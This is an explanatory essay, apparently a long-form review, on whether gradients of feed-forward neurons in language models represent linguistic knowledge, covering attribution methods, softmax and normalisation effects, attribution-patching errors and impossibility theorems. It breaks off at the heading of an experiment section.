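# Can Neuron Gradients in Language Models Represent Linguistic Knowledge?

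## Neurons, activations, gradients and what it means to represent knowledge

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Nobody programs rules of grammar into it, yet after "The keys to the cabinet" a good model scores "are" above "is". Interpretability researchers look inside the network for what produces this behaviour, and some study single neurons, though even a mid-sized model has several hundred thousand. A neuron's activation is how strongly it fires on a text, and its gradient is how much a chosen output would change if it fired a little more. Researchers have looked for grammar and facts in activations for years. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) argued in *Neuron Empirical Gradient* that gradients capture a model's language skills too. Whether they are right depends partly on experiments and partly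 on how one defines "represent".

### The feed-forward neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. At each position the model keeps a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each block computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

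Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, write the older form of the feed-forward block as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xK^\top + b_1)\,V + b_2,$$

where $x$ is the running state and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. Neuron $i$ owns one input vector $k_i$ (from $K$) and one output vector $v_i$ (from $V$). It multiplies the state by $k_i$, adds a constant, applies $f$, and so arrives at a single number $a_i$, its activation. It then adds $a_i v_i$ to the running state. Training fixes the output vector once and for all. From text to text only $a_i$ varies, so a neuron can push the state along just one line, and the activation sets how far and in which direction.

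Llama models use a gated version of this block. According to *Prox* (2026), the gated design called SwiGLU is the most widely adopted one, found in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral among others. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, spell it out for a single neuron, which now has two input vectors:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

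Here $x$ is the running state after a rescaling step. Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. The gate therefore mostly determines whether the neuron fires, and the other factor determines the sign of its activation. This lets a gated neuron add or subtract its output vector, whereas a neuron with the older ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can only add it.

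*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) gives a real example from subject-verb agreement. In Google's Gemma 2B, the feed-forward block of layer 13 contributes to the choice between singular and plural verb forms, and neuron 2069 contributes the most within that block. A positive activation of this neuron pushes the state towards plural verb forms and away from singular ones, and a negative activation does the reverse. Other influential neurons in the model behave similarly.

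Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector doesn't change what the neuron does. The flip reverses the sign of the neuron's activation on every text and the sign of any output's gradient with respect to that activation. The sign of either one alone is therefore arbitrary, but their product stays the same.

Some of the older literature uses "neuron" more loosely. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), it means any single dimension of any component's output, including the running state. Feed-forward units are better suited to individual study because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for using the hidden units rather than the block's final output.

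### Activation, gradient and attribution

The activation $a_i$ needs no further definition. It has one value for each neuron, each text and each position in the text.

To define a gradient one must first choose an output score $m$. For agreement, Arora and colleagues take the difference between two logits, say the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. On any one sentence this is the same number, since the conversion from logits to probabilities divides both by a common factor that cancels. The gradient of neuron $i$ is

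$$g_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i},$$

the rate at which the score rises as the neuron's activation rises, while the rest of the network responds as it normally would. One backward pass through the network gives this number for every neuron at once.

Multiplying the two gives an attribution, an estimate of how much the neuron is contributing to the score at present. The reasoning, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in their survey of interpretability methods, starts from the fact that a small change $\delta$ in the activation changes the score by about $g_i\delta$. Silencing the neuron means a change of $-a_i$. The score should then fall by about

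$$a_i \times g_i.$$

This treats the slope as constant all the way from $a_i$ down to zero. Integrated gradients drop that assumption and average the slope along the way, starting from some baseline value $a_i'$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (a_i - a_i')\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\right|_{a_i' + \alpha(a_i - a_i')} d\alpha .$$

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) devised the method for a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and showed that the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and at the baseline. Arora and colleagues apply it to single neurons. When only one neuron moves, the integral equals $m(a_i) - m(a_i')$ exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which is the effect of setting that neuron to its baseline, with the sign reversed. In practice, researchers approximate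 the integral with a few steps; Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes.

Suppose now that a model has processed "The key to the cabinet", that $m$ is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", and that three of its neurons have these invented values:

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A ranks first by activation. B ranks first by gradient, because raising it by one unit would add about 0.5 to the margin in favour of "is", compared with 0.1 for C and nothing for A. C ranks first by the product of the two, because it is the only one that is both active and has a nonzero gradient on this input, though its effect is small. All three rankings are correct, but they measure different things: how strongly a neuron responds to the text, how much changing it would move the answer, and how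 much it is moving the answer now.

Integrated gradients could rank any of the three highest, depending on facts not in the table. With a baseline of zero, B gets 0 because its activation is already 0, and C gets 0.2 if its slope is steady. A's score is uncertain because its slope is zero at 5 but may be positive at lower activations. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, but integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 still assign the full 1. If A behaves like this, it is the most important of the three, even though its gradient and the product are both zero.

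Another possible baseline is the activation on the sentence with the plural subject, "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose B's activation is −3 there, while A and C have the same values in both sentences. If the gradient is constant between the two activations, B's score is now 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and A and C score zero. Only B separates singular from plural in this example, even though its activation on the singular sentence is zero.

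The example also brings out a difference in what the two quantities belong to. Once the model has processed the sentence, C stands at 2 regardless of which continuation the researcher is interested in. C's gradient doesn't exist until the researcher has picked a score. It is 0.1 for "is" over "are", −0.1 for "are" over "is", and some other number for "was" over "were". A multiple-choice question with four options yields four gradients per neuron and one activation. Another way to put this is that the activation depends on the text and on the part of the network before the neuron, while the gradient depends on the part after it, which leads to the chosen answer. (The text still has some influence on the gradient, because it sets the state in which the later parts operate.)

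In the final version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage of gradients. They write that activation methods "rely only on forward pass signals" and so cope poorly with tasks that have more than two labels. This is partly right, but the extra numbers are available only because the researcher has supplied the list of answers. A gradient can also miss information, as it does with neuron 2069. This neuron's output vector points towards plural verbs whatever the subject is, so its direct effect on the plural-over-singular score, per unit of activation, is much the same after "key" as after "keys". Its activation does change with the subject, so for this neuron at least, the activation carries the subject's number and the gradient reflects the link to verb forms.

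### Decodable, used, stored

"The model represents number agreement" can mean that the information can be decoded from the model's internals, that the model uses it in choosing a word, or that its weights store it. Much of the disagreement over gradients comes from switching between these meanings.

Researchers test decodability with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the subject is plural, from the model's internal quantities. If the probe does well on new sentences, those quantities contain information about the property. But this is a weak sense of "represents", since a probe may do well just by memorising which words carry which label. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts, researchers therefore introduced control tasks, in which the labels are random and a good probe should fail. *Information-Theoretic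 Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a more basic objection. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and under mild assumptions the vectors in a model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. So showing that the information is present is not a discovery, but a probe can show how accessible it is and, when the probe gets only a few neurons, how concentrated it is.

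Whether the model uses the information is a separate question, which researchers test by intervention, changing an activation during a run and observing the output. They can set the neuron to zero, set it to its average over many texts, or copy in its value from the other sentence of a minimal pair. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one place, usually one grammatical and one not. In agreement experiments, the difference is often just whether the subject is singular or plural. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found that the information neurons encode is not the same as the information the model uses.

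*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) provides a particularly clean case because the correct method for processing bracket sequences is known. Probes could decode three variables: the depth of nesting, a measure of distance, and the top of the stack, which is the next bracket to be closed. Removing the directions that encode depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link to the top-of-stack bracket severely damaged it. The interventions were of different kinds, and brackets are not English, but the result is enough to show that models don't always use the information that probes can decode from them.

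Some philosophers would reserve the word "represent" for this stronger sense. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding that a system represents something only if it uses the information to perform its task. The paper objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about what a system represents less general, and so less useful as explanations.

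Gradients and attributions are close to interventions, but they only estimate what an intervention would do. Yao and colleagues treat attribution as a "hypothesis generator" and then test the neurons it selects by changing their activations. An effect on the answer also doesn't show what the neuron contributes. Sajjad and colleagues point out that attribution finds neurons that matter for a prediction but doesn't show which concept they have learned. For example, a neuron that makes "is" more likely relative to "are" might detect a singular subject, or it might equally favour common words.

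Activations and gradients both vanish when the run ends, so any knowledge that remains must be stored in the model's weights. Evidence of storage comes from editing weights and checking what changes, or from examining the weights directly, as Gerstner and Schütze do when they compare a neuron's input and output vectors. A pattern that recurs across thousands of texts is also indirect evidence, because those runs share the same weights. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that feed-forward layers behave like associative memories and that particular facts in them can be edited. It adds that this work doesn't explain how the model retrieves a stored fact in response to a question during an ordinary run.

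### Grammar, facts and skills

Linguistic knowledge, in the narrow sense, is knowledge of a language's system, such as that a plural subject takes a plural verb or that "cabinet" is a noun. Factual knowledge is about the world, such as that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. Skill at a task is the ability to do something, such as label a film review as positive, and it usually draws on both kinds of knowledge.

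Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, point out that the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on word frequency, plausibility and the model's world knowledge, as well as on grammaticality. A gradient is the derivative of an output score, so it reflects all of these factors too. Minimal pairs control for most of the non-grammatical ones. For example, changing "have" to "has" in "The secretaries near the cars have" keeps the topic and every other word the same. Agreement is also hard to predict from word-to-word statistics because, as Yao and colleagues note, any number of words may separate the subject from its verb. A model has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the position before the verb, and favour the matching form there.

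Studies of skill neurons cover a wider range of tasks. Wang and colleagues, who coined the term, used seven tasks in sentiment analysis, inference between sentences and topic classification. They argued that their neurons encoded these high-level skills and not low-level ones such as recognising parts of speech. Zhao and colleagues assembled 22 multiple-choice tasks and class four as linguistic: part-of-speech tagging, dividing sentences into phrases, recognising names, and detecting grammatical errors. Recognising names also draws on facts, and picking the option labelled "noun" from a list is not the same as using a noun correctly. Like many native speakers, a model might manage agreement perfectly and still be poor at naming parts of speech on request.

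### How the question arose

Early work on single neurons relied on activations. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), for instance, applied a probing classifier to neurons (in the looser sense) in four models, including BERT and XLNet, to see whether individual units capture linguistic information. Wang and colleagues later studied the feed-forward units of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. They placed trainable vectors in front of each text, recorded each neuron's average activation on those vectors, and treated activations above that average as predicting one label and those below it as predicting the other. They called the neurons that predicted labels most accurately skill neurons. Adding random noise to these neurons reduced performance much more than adding it to randomly chosen neurons. This test went beyond decoding, but a loss of accuracy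 under noise doesn't show what a neuron contributes.

In the first version of their paper, from December 2024, Zhao and colleagues kept the general scheme but replaced the activations with estimates of gradients, meaning the slope of the output probability as the activation shifts. They wrote that earlier studies had used activations to find skill neurons, but that the representational capacity of these gradients was "still underexplored". The claim is narrow because gradients were already a standard tool for locating neurons. Sajjad and colleagues, for example, describe work by Dai and others that used integrated gradients to find the neurons behind particular facts. The new step was to train classifiers that pick the right answer from the gradients themselves.

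The case that gradients represent linguistic knowledge is strongest when it starts from behaviour. On this view, knowing agreement means favouring "are" after a plural subject, and a neuron's part in that knowledge is its effect on the choice. An activation alone doesn't reveal this effect, as neuron A shows. Gradients reveal it for every neuron, including silent ones like B, and separately for each candidate answer. Zhao and colleagues also proposed that knowledge is not a fixed pattern of firing, since different patterns can produce the same output probability. If so, the connections between neurons and answers are what stays stable. If a simple vote over gradients also picks the right answer on unseen texts, those connections carry the skill in a form that generalises.

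The opposing view is that a gradient is a measurement of the model and not a part of it. The model does not compute gradients when it processes a text. The researcher computes them after choosing an answer, and no later layer has access to them. Activations, by contrast, have effects inside the network. For example, an attention head writes a signal about the subject's number into the running state, neuron 2069 responds to that signal, and the neuron's output pushes towards the matching verb form. A gradient is a function of the text, the weights and the chosen answers, so if a model already handles agreement well, a classifier should be able to recover the right verb from its gradients, wherever and in whatever form the model stores the knowledge. On this view, the gradient is a good guide to which neurons to test, but the knowledge itself is in the weights and the activations they produce.

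## What the mathematics allows a gradient to show

### No new information about the text

The objection that a gradient is a measurement of the model and not a part of it has a precise form. Let $h$ stand for everything a network computes as it processes a text: the running state at every position and layer, the attention weights, the neuron activations and the final logits. For fixed weights $\theta$ and a fixed target token $t$ (the word whose score the researcher differentiates), the backward pass is a calculation that takes $h$ and returns the gradients,

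$$g = G_{\theta,t}(h).$$

A calculation can't add information about the text that its input lacks. If $Y$ is some property of the text, such as whether the subject is plural, then

$$I(Y;g)\;\le\; I(Y;h)\;\le\; I(Y;\text{text}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The objection to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rests on the same principle. A probe with access to the whole forward pass and no limit on its complexity could do whatever a gradient probe does, if only by carrying out the backward pass itself.

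This holds for the forward pass as a whole, not for each neuron. The gradients of a hundred neurons may well carry information that those neurons' activations lack. The argument also assumes that the choice of target doesn't depend on the right answer. If a researcher takes the gradient of "is" on singular sentences and of "are" on plural ones, the choice of token already reveals the label, and a probe may only detect that choice. Zhao and colleagues avoid this when testing their classifiers by computing gradients for every candidate answer and comparing them.

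To see how one neuron's gradient can carry more than its activation, take an early neuron E and a later gated neuron L, with invented numbers and no normalisation. L's input vector picks up E's output vector with strength 1, L's gate vector ignores it, and each unit of L's activation adds 0.5 to the score $m$ for "is" over "are". If E has no other route to the output, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_E} = 0.5 \times \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\times 1 .$$

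Suppose the Swish term is 2 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one. E's gradient is then 1 after "key" and 0 after "keys", even if E fires equally on both. In that case, someone who looks only at E can tell whether the subject is singular or plural from the gradient but not from the activation. The gradient is in effect a copy of L's gate, so it adds nothing for someone who already has that gate.

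In a real network, the gradient sums over every path from the neuron to the output, so it combines the effects of many later gates, attention weights and normalisation factors. It can also depend on words after the neuron's position. In a model that reads from left to right, a neuron's activation at "key" is the same whether "to the cabinet" or "to the cabinets" follows, but its gradient may differ because the neuron's effect on the verb depends on how much later positions attend to "key".

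So the only informational advantage a gradient can have over the full set of activations is that it can make information easier to read from a few neurons. Comparing a gradient probe with an activation probe on the same neurons isn't quite even, because the gradients also depend on the state of later layers. The comparison should also include activations from those layers.

A purely linear network shows where the imported information comes from. If $m=\sum_i c_i a_i$, the gradient of neuron $i$ is $c_i$ on every text, so it carries no information about the text at all. Gradients vary between texts only because of nonlinear steps such as gates, attention, normalisation and the conversion to probabilities. (The nearly linear response that Zhao and colleagues measured when they shifted single neurons doesn't contradict this, since a slope can be steady around each text and still differ from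 one text to the next.)

### The model's answer inside the gradient

The last nonlinear step is softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities. Zhao and colleagues take their gradients after this step, of a token's probability and not of its logit. With $z_k$ for the logit of token $k$, the probability of the target is

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

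Differentiating the second expression with respect to a neuron's activation $a$ gives

$$\frac{1}{p_t}\frac{dp_t}{da} = \frac{dz_t}{da} - \sum_k p_k \frac{dz_k}{da},$$

and multiplying by $p_t$ gives the gradient of the probability:

$$\frac{dp_t}{da} = p_t\left(\frac{dz_t}{da} - \sum_k p_k\frac{dz_k}{da}\right).$$

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same formula for image classifiers. The bracket is the neuron's effect on the target's logit minus its average effect on all logits, where each logit is weighted by its current probability. A neuron that raises all logits equally gets a gradient of zero because it changes no probability.

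A model's predictions do not determine the gradient of a single logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the model's predictions and loss unchanged but can alter the logit gradients arbitrarily. The gradients of the logit for "is" could therefore pick out different neurons in two models that behave identically. Taking the difference between two logits removes the problem because the added function cancels.

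The factor $p_t$ outside the bracket is the probability the model assigns to $t$ as the answer. Suppose a model assigns 0.04 to option A and 0.01 to option B. If a neuron's bracket is equally large for both options, its gradient is four times larger for A. The probabilities contribute the same factor of four to every other neuron's gradient. A classifier that picks the option with the largest gradients may therefore be recovering the model's own ranking of the options, regardless of what the neurons do.

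This bias persists when the options hold all the probability, provided there are more than two of them. For example, four options might have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If a neuron's effects on their logits are independent random numbers of equal variance, its gradient is typically about twice as large for the favourite as for any other option. Its gradients therefore tend to identify the model's answer, even though the neuron has no connection to the task by construction.

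With exactly two options the formula simplifies. Since $p_2 = 1-p_1$,

$$\frac{dp_1}{da} = p_1p_2\left(\frac{dz_1}{da}-\frac{dz_2}{da}\right) = -\frac{dp_2}{da}.$$

For example, let the probabilities be 0.8 and 0.2 and the logit gradients 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average of the logit gradients is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. The gradient of the first probability is then 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.26) = +0.032, and that of the second is 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.26) = −0.032. They have to be exact opposites, because whatever one option gains the other loses, and this alone would explain the near-perfect negative correlation between "yes" and "no" gradients that Zhao and colleagues report for a paraphrase task. The choice of score makes a visible difference for the same neuron on the same text:

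| Score | Gradient for option 1 | Gradient for option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Probability | +0.032 | −0.032 |
| Logarithm of the probability | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| Logit minus the other option's logit | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the probability gradients at +0.032 and −0.032. In the two-option case, the softmax factor therefore depends on how confident the model is but not on which option is more likely. The factor $p_1p_2$ is 0.25 when the options are equally likely, 0.16 at 80% confidence and about 0.01 at 99%. The gradient of the log-probability lacks the outer factor, so it is always larger in size for the less likely option.

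Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities over logits, arguing that the gradient of the correct class's probability captures the whole effect on the training loss. They make an exception for methods that work poorly when gradients vanish near full confidence, and suggest log-probabilities as a third option. For a researcher asking what information a neuron carries about agreement, the logit difference seems safer than any of these because it keeps the model's confidence out of the measurement.

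The outer factor could also explain why Zhao and colleagues found that gradients were on average 5.36 times larger across their 22 tasks when the prompt included worked examples. They take the increase as a sign that the examples activate skill neurons, but the examples also indicate which words count as answers. If this raises an option's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and the bracket doesn't change, every neuron's gradient for that option grows fivefold.

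### How normalisation puts the answer into the sign

In the two-option case, the sign of the gradient depends on the logit difference, $z = z_1 - z_2$. In models such as Llama, this sign can vary from text to text even for a neuron in the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the next word, because these models rescale the running state before they compute the logits. Without the rescaling, the sign would be the same for every text, since the neuron adds to the state an output vector that points towards either "is" or "are", and no further block intervenes. The following derivation is original, so it deserves more checking than the softmax formula.

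Let $x$ be the final running state, with $d$ entries, and let $w$ be the neuron's output vector, so that raising the activation by one unit adds $w$ to $x$. RMS normalisation divides the state by its root mean square,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{x\cdot x}{d}},$$

and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. (In practice there is also a tiny constant inside the root, which the derivation ignores.) The model obtains each logit by taking the product of the result with that token's unembedding vector, a vector of weights that the model stores for every token in its vocabulary. Let $u$ be the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two options, with the learned constants multiplied in. Then

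$$z = \frac{u\cdot x}{s}.$$

Raising $a$ changes the top of this fraction at the rate $u\cdot w$. It also changes the bottom. From $s^2 = x\cdot x/d$ it follows that $ds/da = (x\cdot w)/(ds)$, where the $ds$ on the right is the width times the root mean square. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{dz}{da} = \frac{u\cdot w}{s} - \frac{u\cdot x}{s^2}\cdot\frac{x\cdot w}{d\,s} = \frac{1}{s}\left(u\cdot w - \frac{z\,(x\cdot w)}{d\,s}\right).$$

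The term $u\cdot w$ is the neuron's direct push towards option 1, which depends only on the weights. The other term arises because a neuron that points along the current state makes the state longer. Normalisation then scales the state back down, which shrinks the existing margin $z$, so the neuron weakens the model's existing preference, whichever option that favours.

When $x\cdot w$ is positive, the gradient is positive as long as $z$ lies below

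$$z^* = \frac{d\,s\,(u\cdot w)}{x\cdot w}$$

and negative when $z$ lies above it. When $x\cdot w$ is negative, the signs are the other way round. As an example, take $s=2$, $u\cdot w = 0.01$ and $(x\cdot w)/(ds) = 0.005$, which puts the threshold at 2. At $z=-3$ the gradient is +0.0125, at $z=1$ it is +0.0025, and at $z=3$ it is −0.0025. The sign thus reveals whether the model's margin has passed a threshold that belongs to this neuron.

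If a neuron has no direct connection to either option, so that $u\cdot w=0$, its threshold is zero and its gradient changes sign exactly when the model changes its answer. If the neuron's alignment with the final state also keeps the same sign across texts, a probe could read the model's choice of verb from this one gradient, even though the neuron has nothing to do with verbs. If a neuron's output vector instead points strongly towards plural verb forms, its threshold lies beyond any margin the model can produce, so its gradient never changes sign. The model can reach a neuron's threshold only if the neuron's output vector aligns more closely with the final state than with $u$.

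For two options that hold all the probability, the text affects a last-layer neuron's gradient only through $z$, $s$ and $x\cdot w$. That limits what a probe can find there, but the probe can still outperform the model. For example, a model might answer "yes" to every question, with a margin of 3 when "yes" is right and 1 when "no" is right. It would score 50% on a balanced test. The neuron with a threshold of 2 would separate the two groups perfectly, but so would a threshold of 2 on the margin itself. A gradient probe should therefore beat a classifier that uses only the option logits before anyone credits the neurons with the skill.

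How often this happens in practice depends on quantities the derivation does not fix. Both $s$ and $x\cdot w$ vary from text to text, so the threshold moves, and if it moves too much the sign becomes noise. The normalisation term is also small in wide models. For neurons in earlier layers, the gradient passes through the normalisation before every later block and the final normalisation, so no formula this simple describes it.

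### Saturation, cancellation and the missing curve

A neuron's gradient may contain little information about the text and still be good for predicting the effect of an intervention. Researchers often use it for attribution patching, in which they multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on two sentences to estimate the effect of copying the activation from one sentence to the other. The main weakness of this use is that the gradient gives the slope of a curve at only one point. *AtP* (2024), which develops a more reliable version of the technique, lists saturation and cancellation among the failure modes of attribution patching.

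Saturation means the curve is flat where the researcher measures it but not everywhere. This happens in the ReLU example from Sundararajan and colleagues, and it also happens in attention. Suppose an attention head gives a word a weight of 0.001. The slope of the weight with respect to the head's score for that word is also about 0.001, so a linear estimate predicts that raising the score by 6.9 would add only 0.007 to the weight. The weight actually rises to 0.5 if the other scores stay the same. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after the score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$.

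Redundancy also produces saturation. Suppose two neurons with activations $a$ and $b$ contribute to a score $m=\min(1,a+b)$, and both activations are 1. Either neuron alone is enough to keep the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, and a test that silences one neuron at a time would miss them as well. Silencing both lowers the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients that move both activations together from zero do better, giving each neuron an attribution of 0.5.

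Cancellation occurs when a neuron raises the output along some paths and lowers it along others. If one path contributes +5.0 and another −4.9, the true effect is +0.1, and overestimating the size of the second contribution by just over 2% reverses the sign of the estimated effect. Averaging over texts creates a similar problem. A neuron with a gradient of +0.3 on half of the sentences and −0.3 on the other half has an average gradient of zero, the same as a neuron that never affects the output.

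Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out how large such errors are and where they come from. For a single neuron whose activation changes by $\delta$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$m(a+\delta)-m(a) = \delta\, m'(a) + \tfrac12\delta^2 m''(a) + \text{remainder}.$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang propose measuring its reliability by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first, and they treat a ratio near 1 as a sign that the error may be about as large as the estimate. If the slope is 0.1, the curvature 0.08 and the change −2, the first term is −0.2 and the second is +0.16. The ratio is 0.8, and adding the second term changes the estimate from −0.2 to −0.04.

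The curvature comes mostly from the layers after the neuron. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction. They measured curvature with respect to the neuron's input. For a gradient with respect to the activation itself, all of the curvature must come from later layers, because the neuron's own function has already been applied. Those later layers also give gradients their information about the text.

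Their correction needs only one extra backward pass. A version that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on models of that size. Researchers who want to predict interventions can therefore manage the failures, as long as they check for them.

### Completeness and the impossibility theorem

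Integrated gradients deal with saturation by following the whole curve. Their adding-up property, called completeness, means that for a score $m$ that depends on several activations,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = m(a) - m(a'),$$

where $a$ now stands for the whole list of activations and $a'$ for their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues note that this rules out one kind of failure altogether: if only one activation differs from its baseline and the score differs too, that activation can't receive zero.

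Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the activations. For $m=\min(a_1,a_2)$ with $a_1=1$, $a_2=3$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the full 1 to $a_1$ because it is the smaller activation all along the path from the baseline. Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, averages over the orders in which the two could change and assigns 0.5 to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

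Attribution inside a network also depends on which path the activations follow. Researchers often interpolate between two inputs and let the activations change accordingly. The correct attribution is then conductance, which multiplies each small change in a neuron's activation by the gradient at that point and adds up the products. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) points out that a common shortcut instead multiplies the neuron's overall change by the average gradient. If a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 4 while the gradient is 0.5, then falls back to 0 while the gradient is 0.1, its conductance is 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.6, but the shortcut gives 0. The two methods strongly agreed in the paper's tests, so such cases seem to be rare in language models.

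The choice of baseline matters more. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 and the score depends on it as $m(a)=a^2-a$. The slope at 1 is +1, so raising the activation a little raises the score. The neuron's attribution is +0.25 with a baseline of 0.5, 0 with a baseline of 0, and −2 with a baseline of −1. Each attribution correctly measures the difference in score between the baseline and the actual activation, but none measures the effect of a slight increase in activation.

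*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) turns this observation into a theorem about every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, are both complete and linear. The theorem concerns using only the attributions to distinguish between two ways the model might behave near the current input, such as the score rising or falling as a feature increases.

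The result assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition when the local behaviour is itself piecewise linear. Under these assumptions, no test based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The guaranteed rate of correct detections plus the guaranteed rate of correct rejections can't exceed 1, which a coin flip achieves.

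The proof constructs two networks that behave differently around a neuron's current activation but give the neuron the same attribution. Suppose the activation is 2, the baseline is 0, and the score at 2 is 5. Around 2, the score rises with the activation in one network and falls in the other. Away from 2, each curve can bend so that the score at 0 is 4. The attribution is then 5 − 4 = 1 in both networks, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours and any attribution value.

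Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient reliably separates features that affect the output from features that don't. In their experiments with small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance almost everywhere. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. The logic of the proof also applies to neurons in language models, but the experimental results don't carry over, because the networks were very different from language models and the features were inputs.

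The theorem shows less about neurons than its name suggests, because it is a worst-case result about what one can infer from attributions alone. A researcher with access to the model can also intervene. If the score is linear between the baseline and the actual activation, the slope and the attribution agree and the problem disappears. When only one neuron moves, its integrated gradient still gives the exact effect of setting it to its baseline, but it is a mistake to treat that number as evidence about the slope.

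Arora, Acharya and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their own method, which learns to rank components. At each training step, it picks a random budget $k$, softly keeps the $k$ highest-scoring components at their normal values, and moves the rest towards the values they take on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the model's original behaviour. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so the scores need not sum to any particular total and the method isn't complete. It isn't linear either. With a single component there is nothing to rank, so its score stays at zero. If the method were linear, every score would then have to be zero.

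This part of the reply is weaker than it seems, because the theorem can still apply to attributions that violate completeness. For example, subtracting the average from a set of integrated gradients breaks completeness without changing their ranking, but the theorem covers any test that uses the attributions, including one that first subtracts their average. Arora and colleagues show that after one training step, with a suitable distribution of budgets, their scores are in expectation a positive multiple of these centred integrated gradients, up to a small error. Any gain from their method must therefore come from the later steps.

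They emphasise more strongly that their method directly optimises the goal the researcher cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. That is a good reason to expect useful rankings, and the method leads a public benchmark for locating circuits. But it optimises for a set of components that preserves a behaviour when the others change, which doesn't show whether a given neuron pushes towards "is" or "are". The method also produces one ranking for a whole dataset, with no separate value for each sentence, so unlike a gradient, the ranking can't reflect whether the subject of a particular sentence is singular or plural.

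## Changing one neuron at a time

Before training any classifiers, Zhao and colleagues ran a large-scale test of how well gradients predict the effect of an intervention. Their classifiers take the resulting estimate as input.

### The experiment

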